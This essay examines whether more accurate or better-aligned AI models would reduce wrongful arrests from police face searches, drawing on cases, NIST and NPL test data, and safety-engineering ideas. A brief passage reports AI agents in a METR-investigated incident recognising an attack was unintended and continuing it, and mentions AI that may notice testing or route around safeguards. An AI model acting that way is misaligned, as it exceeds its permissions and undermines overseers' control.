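# When Better Model Alignment Fails to Change System-Level Outcomes

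## The question, its terms, and how a police face search works

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions or values. Most of that work concerns models, which are trained programs that take an input, like a question or a picture, and return an answer. But much of the harm AI can do reaches people through organisations that act on a model's answers, such as banks, hospitals and police forces. These organisations can keep causing the same harm after their models improve. Knowing when this happens, and how much of the harm a better model could have removed, helps people decide whether to put money and effort into the models or the organisations.

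Police face searches are one example. In 2024 Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed on suspicion of cheque fraud after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him with face recognition software. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. The department's policy, as Osorio's complaint describes it, treated a face match as a lead that could not establish anyone's identity by itself. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit against the detective, who denies wrongdoing. The case is still open. On Osorio's account, the policy failed to keep the software's mistake from sending him to jail. Better software might have prevented his arrest, since the detective would have had no reason to look at him if the search had listed the right man first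 or returned nobody. But perhaps a search on another blurred photograph would still have led to someone else's wrongful arrest.

### The terms

A model is the trained software component that turns an input into an output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" to mean one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application. That definition covers only software, and a question about wrongful arrests needs a wider one. Here, "system" means the model together with its settings, data and users, the rules those users work under, and the organisation that acts on the output. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, a police department in Osorio's case, uses it.

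Model-level alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as intended, which includes being accurate and honest about its uncertainty. A system-level outcome is what happens to people in the end, such as whether an innocent man goes to jail. Institutional design means the rules, incentives, roles, checks and penalties that govern how people use a model's output. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) treats institutions as organising the conditions under which capabilities develop, rather than as limits placed on a finished system. The paper is about populations of AI agents, but something similar is plausibly true of a detective, whose habits with a face match will depend on what supervisors ask to see and what a judge will sign.

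Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a bad outcome does not prove a model was misaligned. On this view, the jailing of an innocent man does not by itself show misalignment. An aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside the model, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If every bad result counts as misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all for failure and nobody can test for it. Großmann compares the mistake to hindsight in negligence law, where a court is supposed to judge an act by what was knowable beforehand. For AI, this means setting the target in advance and then checking whether the model met it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes cases in which models meet the target by doing what their operators want, while the operators' institutions work against the interests of everyone else.

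The target of a face search is to rank the faces in a database by their likeness to a photograph. If the culprit is not in the database and the software ranks the most similar innocent man first, it has fully met that target.

Calling a face matcher "aligned" uses the word loosely. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. A face matcher has behaviour but no goals. It can be accurate or inaccurate, and its scores can be a good or poor guide to how far an officer should trust its matches. It cannot want an arrest, notice that someone is testing it or look for a way round a safeguard. Some newer AI can do such things. Großmann cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which AI agents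 recognised that the attack was unintended and continued it.

So the arrests are evidence only on the fairly narrow question of how a component's output affects a person when humans carry out every step in between. They can show whether officers carry out a check that a policy demands, but not whether the check would hold against an AI agent, which Bengio and colleagues define as a system that makes plans to achieve goals and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Face searches also test only one part of model-level alignment, which is accuracy.

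Safety engineers have long worked with a similar distinction. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety "upstream" when developers judge it by probing the model's capabilities, and "downstream" when engineers judge it in the context of use. Their example is the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it moves among frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so engineers limit the force it can apply on contact. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may well be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Testing the robot alone would not tell an engineer which of these controls to fit.

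McDermid and colleagues also describe a change in what engineers look for. Traditionally, engineers analysed failures and assumed that a machine working as intended was safe. That assumption became unreliable as machines grew more autonomous, and engineers, most explicitly in the car industry, now ask whether a system is safe when it does exactly what its designers intended. The discipline developed around physical harm, but McDermid and colleagues extend it to procedures such as sentencing, which is similar to a criminal investigation. A face search that ranks faces correctly and so puts an innocent man at the top of the list is a case for this newer kind of analysis, because no part of the search has failed.

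### From photograph to suspect

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, such as a still from a bank's security camera. The gallery is the database of known faces, often custody photographs. Software locates the face in the probe image, and a neural network reduces it to a template, a compact set of numerical features. The software then compares this template with the template of a gallery face and computes a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are.

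The software then sorts the gallery by score. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a toy example: Pat 3.142, Bob 2.998, Ben 1.602, Zeke 0.707. The scores are not probabilities, and their scale differs between products. In the UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), scores for pairs of pictures of the same person ranged from 3,981 to 18,922.

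The number of candidates to return and the match threshold determine how much of this ranking a person sees. The software leaves any face with a similarity score below the threshold off the candidate list. Both settings are separate from the model, so a police department can lower the threshold without changing the model and get a name from a search that would otherwise have returned none.

A person then compares the photographs in the candidate list with the probe image. The reviewer can conclude that a candidate is the same person, that he is someone else, or that the pictures are too poor to tell. In British searches, more than one officer typically takes part, according to the National Physical Laboratory. Grother and colleagues note that human reviewers also make recognition errors. A candidate who passes the review is a lead, and the main investigation then begins, with questions such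 as where the man was that day and whether anything else ties him to the cheque. Corroboration is evidence other than the face search that links the suspect to the crime.

Testers measure a search engine's accuracy with two rates, and the rates apply to different searches. In a mated search the person in the probe image is also in the gallery. In a non-mated search he is not. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) covers the mated searches:

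$$\mathrm{TPIR}(N,R,T)=\frac{\text{mated searches with the right person in the top } R \text{ and scoring at least } T}{\text{all mated searches}}$$

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers the non-mated ones:

$$\mathrm{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{non-mated searches with at least one candidate scoring at least } T}{\text{all non-mated searches}}$$

Here $N$ is the gallery size, $R$ the number of candidates someone examines, and $T$ the threshold. The false positive rate counts searches, not faces, so a search that returns fifty innocent people counts the same as a search that returns one. Grother and colleagues use a separate measure, selectivity, for the number of wrong faces per search.

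Raising the threshold tends to reduce both false candidates and correct matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, with a gallery of about 180,000 images, a threshold of 2010 produced a false candidate in 5% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. A threshold of 8640 produced no false candidates, but missed the right person in 10% of searches for people who were in it. A range of thresholds between those two produced neither kind of error, on photographs that were mostly of good quality.

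Criminal investigators often use no threshold, and Grother and colleagues give zero as the setting for investigations after the event. This is sensible because the police may have only one photograph from a robbery and enough staff to go through a long list. A threshold could also exclude the right person because the photo is poor. In thousands of the test searches, the correct face came first with a score that a stricter use would have rejected.

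Every score is zero or more, so at $T=0$ every face in the gallery qualifies. The software returns the top $L$ faces, where $L$ is the list length the operator asked for, whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. Every non-mated search therefore produces candidates, and the false positive identification rate is 100% for every algorithm, however accurate.

A little arithmetic shows what this means for the man at the top. Let $q$ be the share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery. Then

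$$P(\text{top candidate is the culprit})=q\times\mathrm{TPIR}(N,1,0).$$

With a flawless model, the second factor is 1 and the probability is $q$. If the gallery included six out of every ten culprits (an invented figure), the top candidate would be innocent in four searches out of ten. Better ranking could not lower that rate, but a threshold could, because it allows the software to return no candidate.

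Candidates further down the list are less likely to be the culprit. The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates per search for its evaluation, but noted that lists in practice may be somewhat shorter. If the gallery holds one picture of each person and there is one culprit, at least 199 of those 200 people had nothing to do with the crime, even when the search has worked. A low score can't clear anyone either, because it may come from a different face or from a poor photograph of the same face. Grother and colleagues therefore list the intended frequency of human involvement in investigations as "always".

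### The argument

When software always returns someone, the police need a later step at which they can drop everyone on the list. Corroboration is meant to be that step. It keeps the face match from being what McDermid and colleagues call a single point of failure, a fault that can create the hazard on its own. Cases like Osorio's suggest the following argument.

1. The harm passed through a chain of steps: a search, a review, an identification, a warrant, an arrest.
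2. A later step in the chain, corroboration, would have stopped it.
3. The police skipped that step.
4. A better model does not make anyone perform it.

The suggested conclusion is that the institution, not the model, decides the outcome.

The claim that corroboration would have stopped the arrest is a counterfactual. It holds only if evidence in the suspect's favour existed before the arrest and an ordinary inquiry would probably have found it. Osorio had been somewhere else, but that does not show that a detective who looked would have learned this.

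In each case, the claim that the police skipped the step rests on records or testimony. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that an officer testified in a Reno lawsuit that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested in this way.

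The last premise is about what motivates people. A more accurate score does not require a detective to check an alibi, and a detective who has come to trust the software may see less reason to check one.

The conclusion of the four-premise argument is much stronger than a similar position in the alignment literature. Großmann holds that aligning a model is not sufficient to prevent harm, but still considers alignment an important form of risk control. Someone who accepts the four-premise argument as it stands would expect a better model, used in the same police department with the same habits, to leave the number of wrongful arrests about the same.

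## Wrongful arrests in which the corroboration rule was ignored

The best evidence that police departments often act on a face match without corroborating it, as in Osorio's case, is The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (2025). The reporters used government contracts, news stories and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty of these shared records of cases in which a search had led to an arrest, but 17 of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15, spread over 12 states, had arrested people on the basis of a face match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the department's own policy, and one officer's report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

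The figure of 15 depends on what counts as independent evidence. According to the project summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, police often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the two faces or by showing a witness a set of photographs. Some departments think this is enough. Police in Florence, Kentucky, the department in Osorio's case, made four arrests that the newspaper counted as uncorroborated, and the local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, replied that he trusted officers to use their judgement. But the software lists a face because it looks like the probe image, so an officer who agrees that the two look alike adds very little evidence. The newspaper's stricter standard therefore seems better.

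### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis, Missouri. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told the police he remembered almost nothing. Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, studied the surveillance video, asked around at homeless shelters and called Feldman repeatedly. Months later he still had no suspect, so he uploaded a still from the video to a program that searches more than 250,000 mug shots from the St. Louis area.

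The picture was a poor still from footage of the attackers, filmed by a small camera on the side of a parked bus. The man in it had his hood up and a surgical mask over part of his face. According to the program's user manual, accurate candidates require a high-quality image. The city warned officers in its written policy that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision.

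The program returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four. He had no apparent connection to the platform and no history of violent offences, as Shute later acknowledged. His photograph was in the database because police had arrested him for traffic violations and, in 2018, for a burglary that prosecutors did not pursue for lack of evidence.

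On 9 August 2021, officers brought photographs of six men to Feldman's apartment building. Feldman told them again that he remembered very little. The Washington Post reconstructed what followed from a court motion and body-camera footage. Feldman discarded the photographs one at a time until only Gatlin's and another man's were left. He then discarded Gatlin's and pointed to the other man. The detectives did not immediately accept this, and a few moments later Feldman brought Gatlin's photograph back and said he was unsure. Matthew Welle, a city detective, asked him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. When Feldman mentioned a hat or stocking cap, Welle encouraged him to put his hands over the photographs and imagine both men wearing one. Feldman picked Gatlin and looked up at the officer. Welle said "Okay!" and had him circle and sign the photograph.

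The police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint less than a week later. They wrote in it that Gatlin "has been identified", without explaining how. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 cash bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off his ankle monitor while on conditional release and had to return to jail.

The footage of the line-up eventually ended the case. Both sides already had a police report that mentioned the recording, but the prosecutor learned of it only when an officer brought it up in a deposition, months after the arrest. Judge Brian May watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. At the same hearing, Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, took Shute through the blurred still, the search and the line-up, and asked whether he believed this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. "I do not," Shute said. He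 also conceded that steering the witness had been improper. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and in January 2025 Gatlin sued the agencies and officers responsible.

Gatlin could not prove an alibi. He thinks he was at home with his family that morning, but the police first approached him eight months later, and a detective looking for evidence in his favour might well have found none. The corroboration rule would still have protected him, because it requires evidence of guilt, and the police had only an identification by a man who could not remember. So the rule can prevent an arrest even when there is no evidence of innocence, although Osorio's case might suggest otherwise.

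Shute did take another step after the search, so "ignored" slightly oversimplifies what happened to the rule. St. Louis County police told the newspaper that they train officers to find independent evidence and require a supervisor to review such cases, but reviewers can spot a missing line-up much more easily than a bad one. A supervisor who read only that a witness had picked Gatlin could have thought the rule was satisfied.

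### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman with false identity papers took money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Fargo's police had no face recognition software of their own. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, as Sottile reported in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. They submitted the photograph on a fake ID, and the software returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee.

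West Fargo's police gave the result to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the detectives wrongly assumed that someone had also run the surveillance pictures of the woman in the banks. The search had only compared Lipps with the picture on a fake ID, which may not show the person who used it.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detective wrote in court documents that her facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest, according to PPC Land. Her lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had been in North Dakota at the time. Lipps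 disputes the likeness in her complaint, citing differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, initially defended the investigation by saying that the State's Attorney and a judge had each found probable cause, the legal standard for a charge and a warrant (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). That defence holds only if they knew where the match came from. Lipps alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, did not disclose that the match was based on the fake ID (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*). If she is right, the prosecutor and judge could hardly have caught the mistake by reading the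 file.

Officers from a US Marshals task force arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail. According to her own complaint, this was partly because of alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, so the face search does not fully explain how long she was held. In North Dakota she could not pay a $100,000 bond. On 12 December her lawyer told the State's Attorney about evidence that might clear her, including bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts and that nobody had checked before the arrest. She was free 12 days later.

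On 24 March 2026 Zibolski changed his position and admitted to "steps that we overlooked", according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He said he had found no malicious or intentional misconduct. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The next day the Fargo Police Department issued a written policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which prohibits arrests based solely on a search result. Before a case reaches a prosecutor, a supervisor must review it with the investigator to make sure that independent evidence supports it. Officers must also record what else they used to establish identity, such as bank records.

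Lipps differs from Gatlin because of the policy's date. Lipps alleges that Fargo had no face recognition policy when she was arrested, and the policy was first issued on 25 March 2026. If she is right, Fargo's detectives broke no written rule of their own department. They still skipped a step that most departments with such a rule would have required, and that ordinary detective work arguably required anyway.

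According to the complaint, West Fargo did have a rule that only specially trained officers could use the software and that no arrest could be based solely on a match. Its police got the same result from the same model but charged nobody because they did not have enough evidence. This is about the closest thing in the record to a comparison of different institutions using the same model, but it involves only two departments, which were investigating separate incidents. West Fargo may also have had weaker evidence of other kinds, or less pressure to solve its case.

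Lipps sued the city and Heck in federal court on 15 September 2026, seeking $10 million and a jury trial. In *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026), her lawyer says the authorities dismissed the charges but never stated that she had no part in the fraud. *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (Electric 94.9, 2026) reports that Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would stop her from bringing it again. The request was still pending in early December.

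### The evidence police overlooked

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), published a list of 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a false face match. The arrests run from February 2019 to August 2025. The ACLU of Florida counts 15, and other counts differ because they use different definitions. The list includes Gatlin and Lipps but not Osorio or Jason Vernau. The Washington Post counted Vernau, although the software had identified him correctly. The match came from the wrong piece of bank video, which showed him as an ordinary customer.

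Several of the 14 cases are still developing. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched him to someone else. The ACLU and the Innocence Project began supporting him in September 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). An extract from his complaint on the website The Civil Rights Lawyer (2026) lists the papers in his own name that he had with him. Fortune (2023) described how police stopped Randal Quran Reid on a Georgia motorway on his way to his mother's house. The table gives one example of each kind of evidence that the police had or could have obtained.

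| Evidence | Person and year of arrest | What pointed away from the suspect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Randal Quran Reid, 2022 | Arrested in Georgia for crimes in Louisiana, where he says he had never been | Fortune |
| Alibi | Alonzo Sawyer, 2022 | Said he was at his sister-in-law's house during the assault | The Washington Post |
| Bank records | Angela Lipps, 2025 | Records placed her in Tennessee during the North Dakota thefts | ABC News |
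| Height and weight | Trevis Williams, 2025 | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | Yu and Wessler |
| Tattoos | Michael Oliver, 2019 | Full tattoo sleeves, unlike the person in the picture | Yu and Wessler |
| Pregnancy | Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Eight months pregnant, unlike the person in the picture | Yu and Wessler |
| Fingerprints and DNA | Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Traces from the scene pointed to another man | The Washington Post |
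| Identity papers | Jason Killinger, 2023 | Pay stub, vehicle registration and union card in his own name | The Civil Rights Lawyer |

These items vary in strength. Distance is a reason to ask questions, but people travel to commit fraud. Zibolski described the Fargo thefts as the work of an organised group, and police already had a suspect from New Jersey in custody. A relative's word is weaker evidence than a bank record, which is usually weaker than a fingerprint.

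These checks also differ in how much work they would have taken. To find out where Lipps had been, a detective would have needed to request records or make some calls. In Parks's case, the police had already collected fingerprints and DNA and only had to wait for the results, but according to Yu and Wessler, they did not. Height, tattoos and a late pregnancy required no investigation, since anyone who held the suspect's picture next to Woodruff or Oliver could have seen the difference. Someone had the information, or could see it, and went ahead anyway, so missing information doesn't explain those arrests very well.

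The ACLU is an advocate in this dispute and has represented some of the people on its list, so its descriptions give one side. But the basic facts are fairly secure, because the Washington Post also examined eight wrongful arrests, most of them on the ACLU's list, and all eight cases were dismissed. The reporters concluded that basic police work would probably have ruled out most of these people before they were arrested.

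### The police view

Police officers credit face recognition with solving cases that might otherwise have stayed open. Their best-known example is the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators used face searches to help identify people in the crowd, and the inquiry led to more than 1,200 convictions. They also gathered phone location data and social media posts, so they were following the corroboration rule. The inquiry had far more staff than a local detective has for a cheque fraud case, so it does not show that local departments can take the same care in every case.

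Fargo kept the technology after the Lipps case. Its new policy allows searches for unknown suspects in felonies and serious misdemeanours, for possible victims of human trafficking and child sexual abuse, and for dead people who can't be identified by other means. Some of these uses carry no risk of a wrongful arrest.

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* goes further and blames officers. It argues that the software, if anything, does its job too well, because it finds people who really do look like the suspect. Biometric Update is a trade publication covering the biometrics industry, so it has an obvious reason to like this conclusion. The conclusion fits most of the cases in the table, but it overlooks cases like Gatlin's, in which the software was given a bad picture.

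### Limits of the record

Nobody knows how many people US police have wrongfully arrested after a face search. Only seven states explicitly required disclosure of such searches when The Washington Post published its investigation, and police and prosecutors rarely volunteer the information. Lima learned of the search in Gatlin's case because an officer had mentioned it in a report. If the officer had left it out, the arrest might have looked like the result of an ordinary witness error.

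Even complete police logs would miss some cases, because the arresting department often did not run the search. A casino ran it in Killinger's case, and West Fargo police ran it in Lipps's. An unknown member of an email list ran it in the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom Maryland police had never met. Police in Austin and San Francisco asked neighbouring agencies to run searches that local law barred them from running themselves.

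The total number of searches is also unknown, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be much more alarming if they came from a few hundred searches than from several million. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 police departments use its product, so the number of searches is probably large, but the company does not publicly name most of its customers.

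The 23 departments with usable records are not a random sample. Departments that document their searches well may be more careful than the rest, in which case the problem would be worse elsewhere. But the reporters found some of the 75 departments through news stories, which probably over-represent departments already in trouble. Even among the 40 departments that shared some records, the share that had made an uncorroborated arrest could be anywhere from 38% (15 of 40), if none of the 17 with thin records had made one, to 80% (32 of 40), if all of them had.

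These are also shares of departments, not of arrests. A department counts towards the 15 whether it skipped corroboration once or every time.

Police can arrest the right person on a face match alone, because the software often ranks the culprit first. Of the four people arrested in Florence, one pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending in January 2025. Arresting someone without corroboration is still bad practice, even when the match is correct.

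In every wrongful arrest that the newspaper knew of, the police had failed to connect the person to the crime independently. Most wrongful arrests will lack such evidence, however the police found the suspect, because there is seldom much real evidence against an innocent person. The pattern is a good reason to have the rule, since requiring independent evidence would block many of these arrests, but it doesn't show how often police break the rule.

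To know how often the rule fails, someone would also need to count the cases in which it worked. A detective who gets the wrong name from the software, finds out that the man was at work that day and crosses him off the list produces no arrest, lawsuit or news story. There could be ten such detectives for every Shute, or hardly any.

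## How much a more accurate model would have changed

One argument for expecting a better model to leave the number of wrongful arrests about the same comes from a well-known idea in safety engineering. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual parts. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, defines reliability as the probability that something does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, so a system can be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable.

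One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed in 1999. When it unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as was normal. But the software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so their software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Leveson separates safety from reliability because accidents in complex systems often come from interactions like this one, which the designers did not foresee.

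Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They class a model's benchmark scores, including those for alignment, as properties of a component. Responsible design requires these properties, but they do not establish safety on their own. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adds that an unreliable model can be safe to use if the system around it stops bad outputs from causing harm. A police department whose detectives always checked their leads would be such a system.

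We have to look at the cases to determine how many arrests a better matcher would have prevented, because the points above don't settle it. Leveson claims that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but something can be neither and still make a large difference. Smoke alarms, for example, save lives even though they are neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a house fire.

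### Replacing the matcher with a perfect one

Suppose a police department replaces its face search software with a perfect matcher, which returns the person in the photograph if he is in the gallery and nobody if he is not. Everything else stays the same, including the detective, the photograph and the department's habits. Would the arrest still happen?

Perfect ranking would not be enough, since it still puts an innocent man first whenever the culprit is missing from the gallery.

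Christopher Gatlin would almost certainly have stayed free. Shute had gone months without a suspect before he ran the search, and a perfect matcher would have given him either the attacker or nothing. Officers would then have had no reason to include Gatlin's photograph among the six they showed Feldman. The same goes for Nijeer Parks, whom police arrested although the fingerprints and DNA pointed to someone else. They ignored good evidence, but they would have had no reason to suspect Parks if the software had not produced his name.

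In some cases a person made the decisive mistake, but a perfect matcher would still have prevented it. Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. The Washington Post reported that Michigan's software had returned hundreds of possible matches, and that Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state, picked Williams out of them. She said in a deposition that features such as the growth pattern of his facial hair had persuaded her. A perfect matcher would not have given her hundreds of men to choose from.

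Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Robert Dillon as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested after a face match. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), an algorithm listed him as one of several possible matches to a suspect in grainy footage from a restaurant. The complaint alleges that the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell of the Jacksonville Beach police, treated this as a near-certain identification and skipped routine steps that would have excluded Dillon at once. Gizmodo reported that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer and that licence plate readers had no record of Dillon's vehicle near the restaurant. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. The complaint is mostly about O'Connell's failures, which were serious if its account is accurate,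 but Dillon would probably never have come to his attention without the algorithm's list.

Angela Lipps's case is harder to judge, because the search used the photograph on a fake ID. A perfect matcher would have returned the woman in that photograph, which would have given the police a good lead if she was one of the thieves. But if the thieves had used a stranger's picture, the police might have arrested another innocent woman based on a correct match.

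A perfect matcher would have prevented most of the known arrests, but this is partly because of how people compiled the cases. The ACLU's list covers arrests that followed a false match, and a perfect matcher makes no false matches by definition. The Washington Post's eight cases are a fairer test because they include a man whom the software identified correctly. A perfect matcher would have prevented seven of those eight arrests.

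The police might also have settled on the wrong person by other means. The Washington Post cites a database of exonerations in which 986 cases since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness. A detective with no match might rely more on a witness. This seems unlikely in Gatlin's case, since Feldman remembered almost nothing and the investigation had stalled. In cases with a confident witness or a local suspect, a perfect matcher might have saved one innocent person but left another at risk.

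### Jason Vernau

The eighth case is Jason Vernau, a 49-year-old medical entrepreneur who spent three days in a Miami jail in July 2024. The Washington Post first reported the case, using documents that prosecutors had shared. Police accused Vernau of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque at a Truist bank branch. They had run an image from the bank's surveillance camera through face recognition software, which correctly identified Vernau as the man in the picture.

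But Vernau had gone to the branch on the day of the fraud to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and a Truist investigator sent police the clip of him by mistake, according to a prosecutor's summary of the case. His defence lawyer said the police never checked his bank accounts or the transaction's timestamp. Vernau recalls asking the detectives where his fingerprints and signature were on the cheque, and whether a picture of him at a bank was all the proof they had.

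Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the Miami police opened an internal investigation into how officers had handled it. When The Washington Post published its report in January 2025, Vernau was still trying to get the charges removed from his record. Truist declined to comment.

A perfect matcher would also have identified Vernau, and a worse one might have missed him and spared him the arrest. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software met its specification and harm followed anyway, although here someone outside the software also made an ordinary mistake. The matcher could identify the man in the video but not determine whether he had cashed the bad cheque. Comparing the time on the video with the time of the transaction would probably have shown whether he had.

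Cases like Vernau's may be more common than one in eight. Lawyers and reporters investigating face recognition errors look for mistaken identity, so they have less reason to be suspicious when the software has picked the right face.

### The same model at different thresholds

A matcher can return nobody when the culprit is absent, as one commercial product did under test conditions. The National Physical Laboratory tested the product, an algorithm made by Idemia, and the British government published the results in December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025), the government intends to use this algorithm in a new national matching service. Police forces currently search their national database with a different algorithm.

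The laboratory searched photographs of 401 volunteers against a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from a police youth organisation. In 3,513 searches the gallery also held a picture of the volunteer, and with no threshold the software ranked that picture first every time. In another 3,914 searches the gallery held no picture of the volunteer, so any candidate the software returned would be false.

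No stranger scored above 3,051 in the searches where the volunteer was absent, and the right picture never scored below 3,981 in those where the volunteer was present. A threshold between these figures therefore accepted every correct match and rejected every stranger.

| Match threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches that returned a false candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100% | 100% |
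| 1860 | 100% | 10% |
| 2010 | 100% | 5% |
| 2343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0% |
| 6040 | 99% | 0% |
| 8640 | 90% | 0% |

Every row uses the same model with a different setting. If the buyer of a nearly perfect matcher uses no threshold, as criminal investigators often do, the matcher will always return an innocent person when the culprit is not in the database.

This complicates the perfect-matcher test, because a perfect matcher combines a good model with a good setting. The model has to separate the right faces from the wrong ones, or a threshold that excludes innocent people will also exclude many culprits. The deployer has to be willing to use that threshold and accept that some searches will return nothing. That willingness can't be assumed, since British police have already reversed one threshold increase.

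The setting also affects how errors are distributed across groups. At a setting of 2010, the software returned a false candidate in 8.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29, but in only 2.8% of searches for people aged 42 and over. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences by ethnicity and sex fell just short of statistical significance. At settings between 3052 and 3981, the software returned no false candidates for any group.

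The test photographs were much better than those in most of the wrongful arrests. The faces were in focus and fully in the frame, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, though the volunteers could wear sunglasses or a sunhat in many of the pictures. The man in Shute's still wore a hood and a surgical mask. The laboratory notes that scores can shift with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold for poorer pictures. For some pictures the two sets of scores presumably overlap, so no threshold would prevent every error.

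Even with zero errors in 3,914 searches, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,300 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval) if the searches were independent. They were not independent, because they came from only 401 people, so the real limit is higher. The laboratory also identified the error-free range from these same searches, so a new set of photographs might shift it.

Two of the volunteers were identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but it scored pictures of the two as high as two pictures of the same person, and the laboratory left these comparisons out of its false positive figures. If only one twin had been in the gallery, the software would probably have matched the other twin to the one in the gallery at a threshold of 3500.

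The laboratory did not test how well officers choose among the candidates. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor-quality images and an officer picking one face from a list. So the error rate that matters most for American police searches is unknown.

### A worked example

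The expected number of wrongful arrests from false matches depends on both the model and the corroboration check. It equals $S \times a \times m \times s$, where $S$ is the number of searches and $a$ is the share of searches in which the photograph shows the culprit but the gallery does not include him. The factor $m$ is the chance that such a search produces a false candidate whom an officer pursues, and $s$ is the chance that police arrest a pursued suspect without corroboration.

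Vernau's case needs a second term. Let $v$ be the share of searches in which the photograph shows an innocent person, whom the software correctly names and an officer pursues. The total is

$$W = S\,a\,m\,s + S\,v\,s.$$

The formula assumes that real corroboration always clears an innocent suspect, so a check as poor as Gatlin's line-up counts as no check. It leaves out searches where the culprit was in the gallery but the officer chose someone else. The rate $m$ depends on the threshold and the human reviewer as well as the model, but for simplicity the example treats it as the model's error rate.

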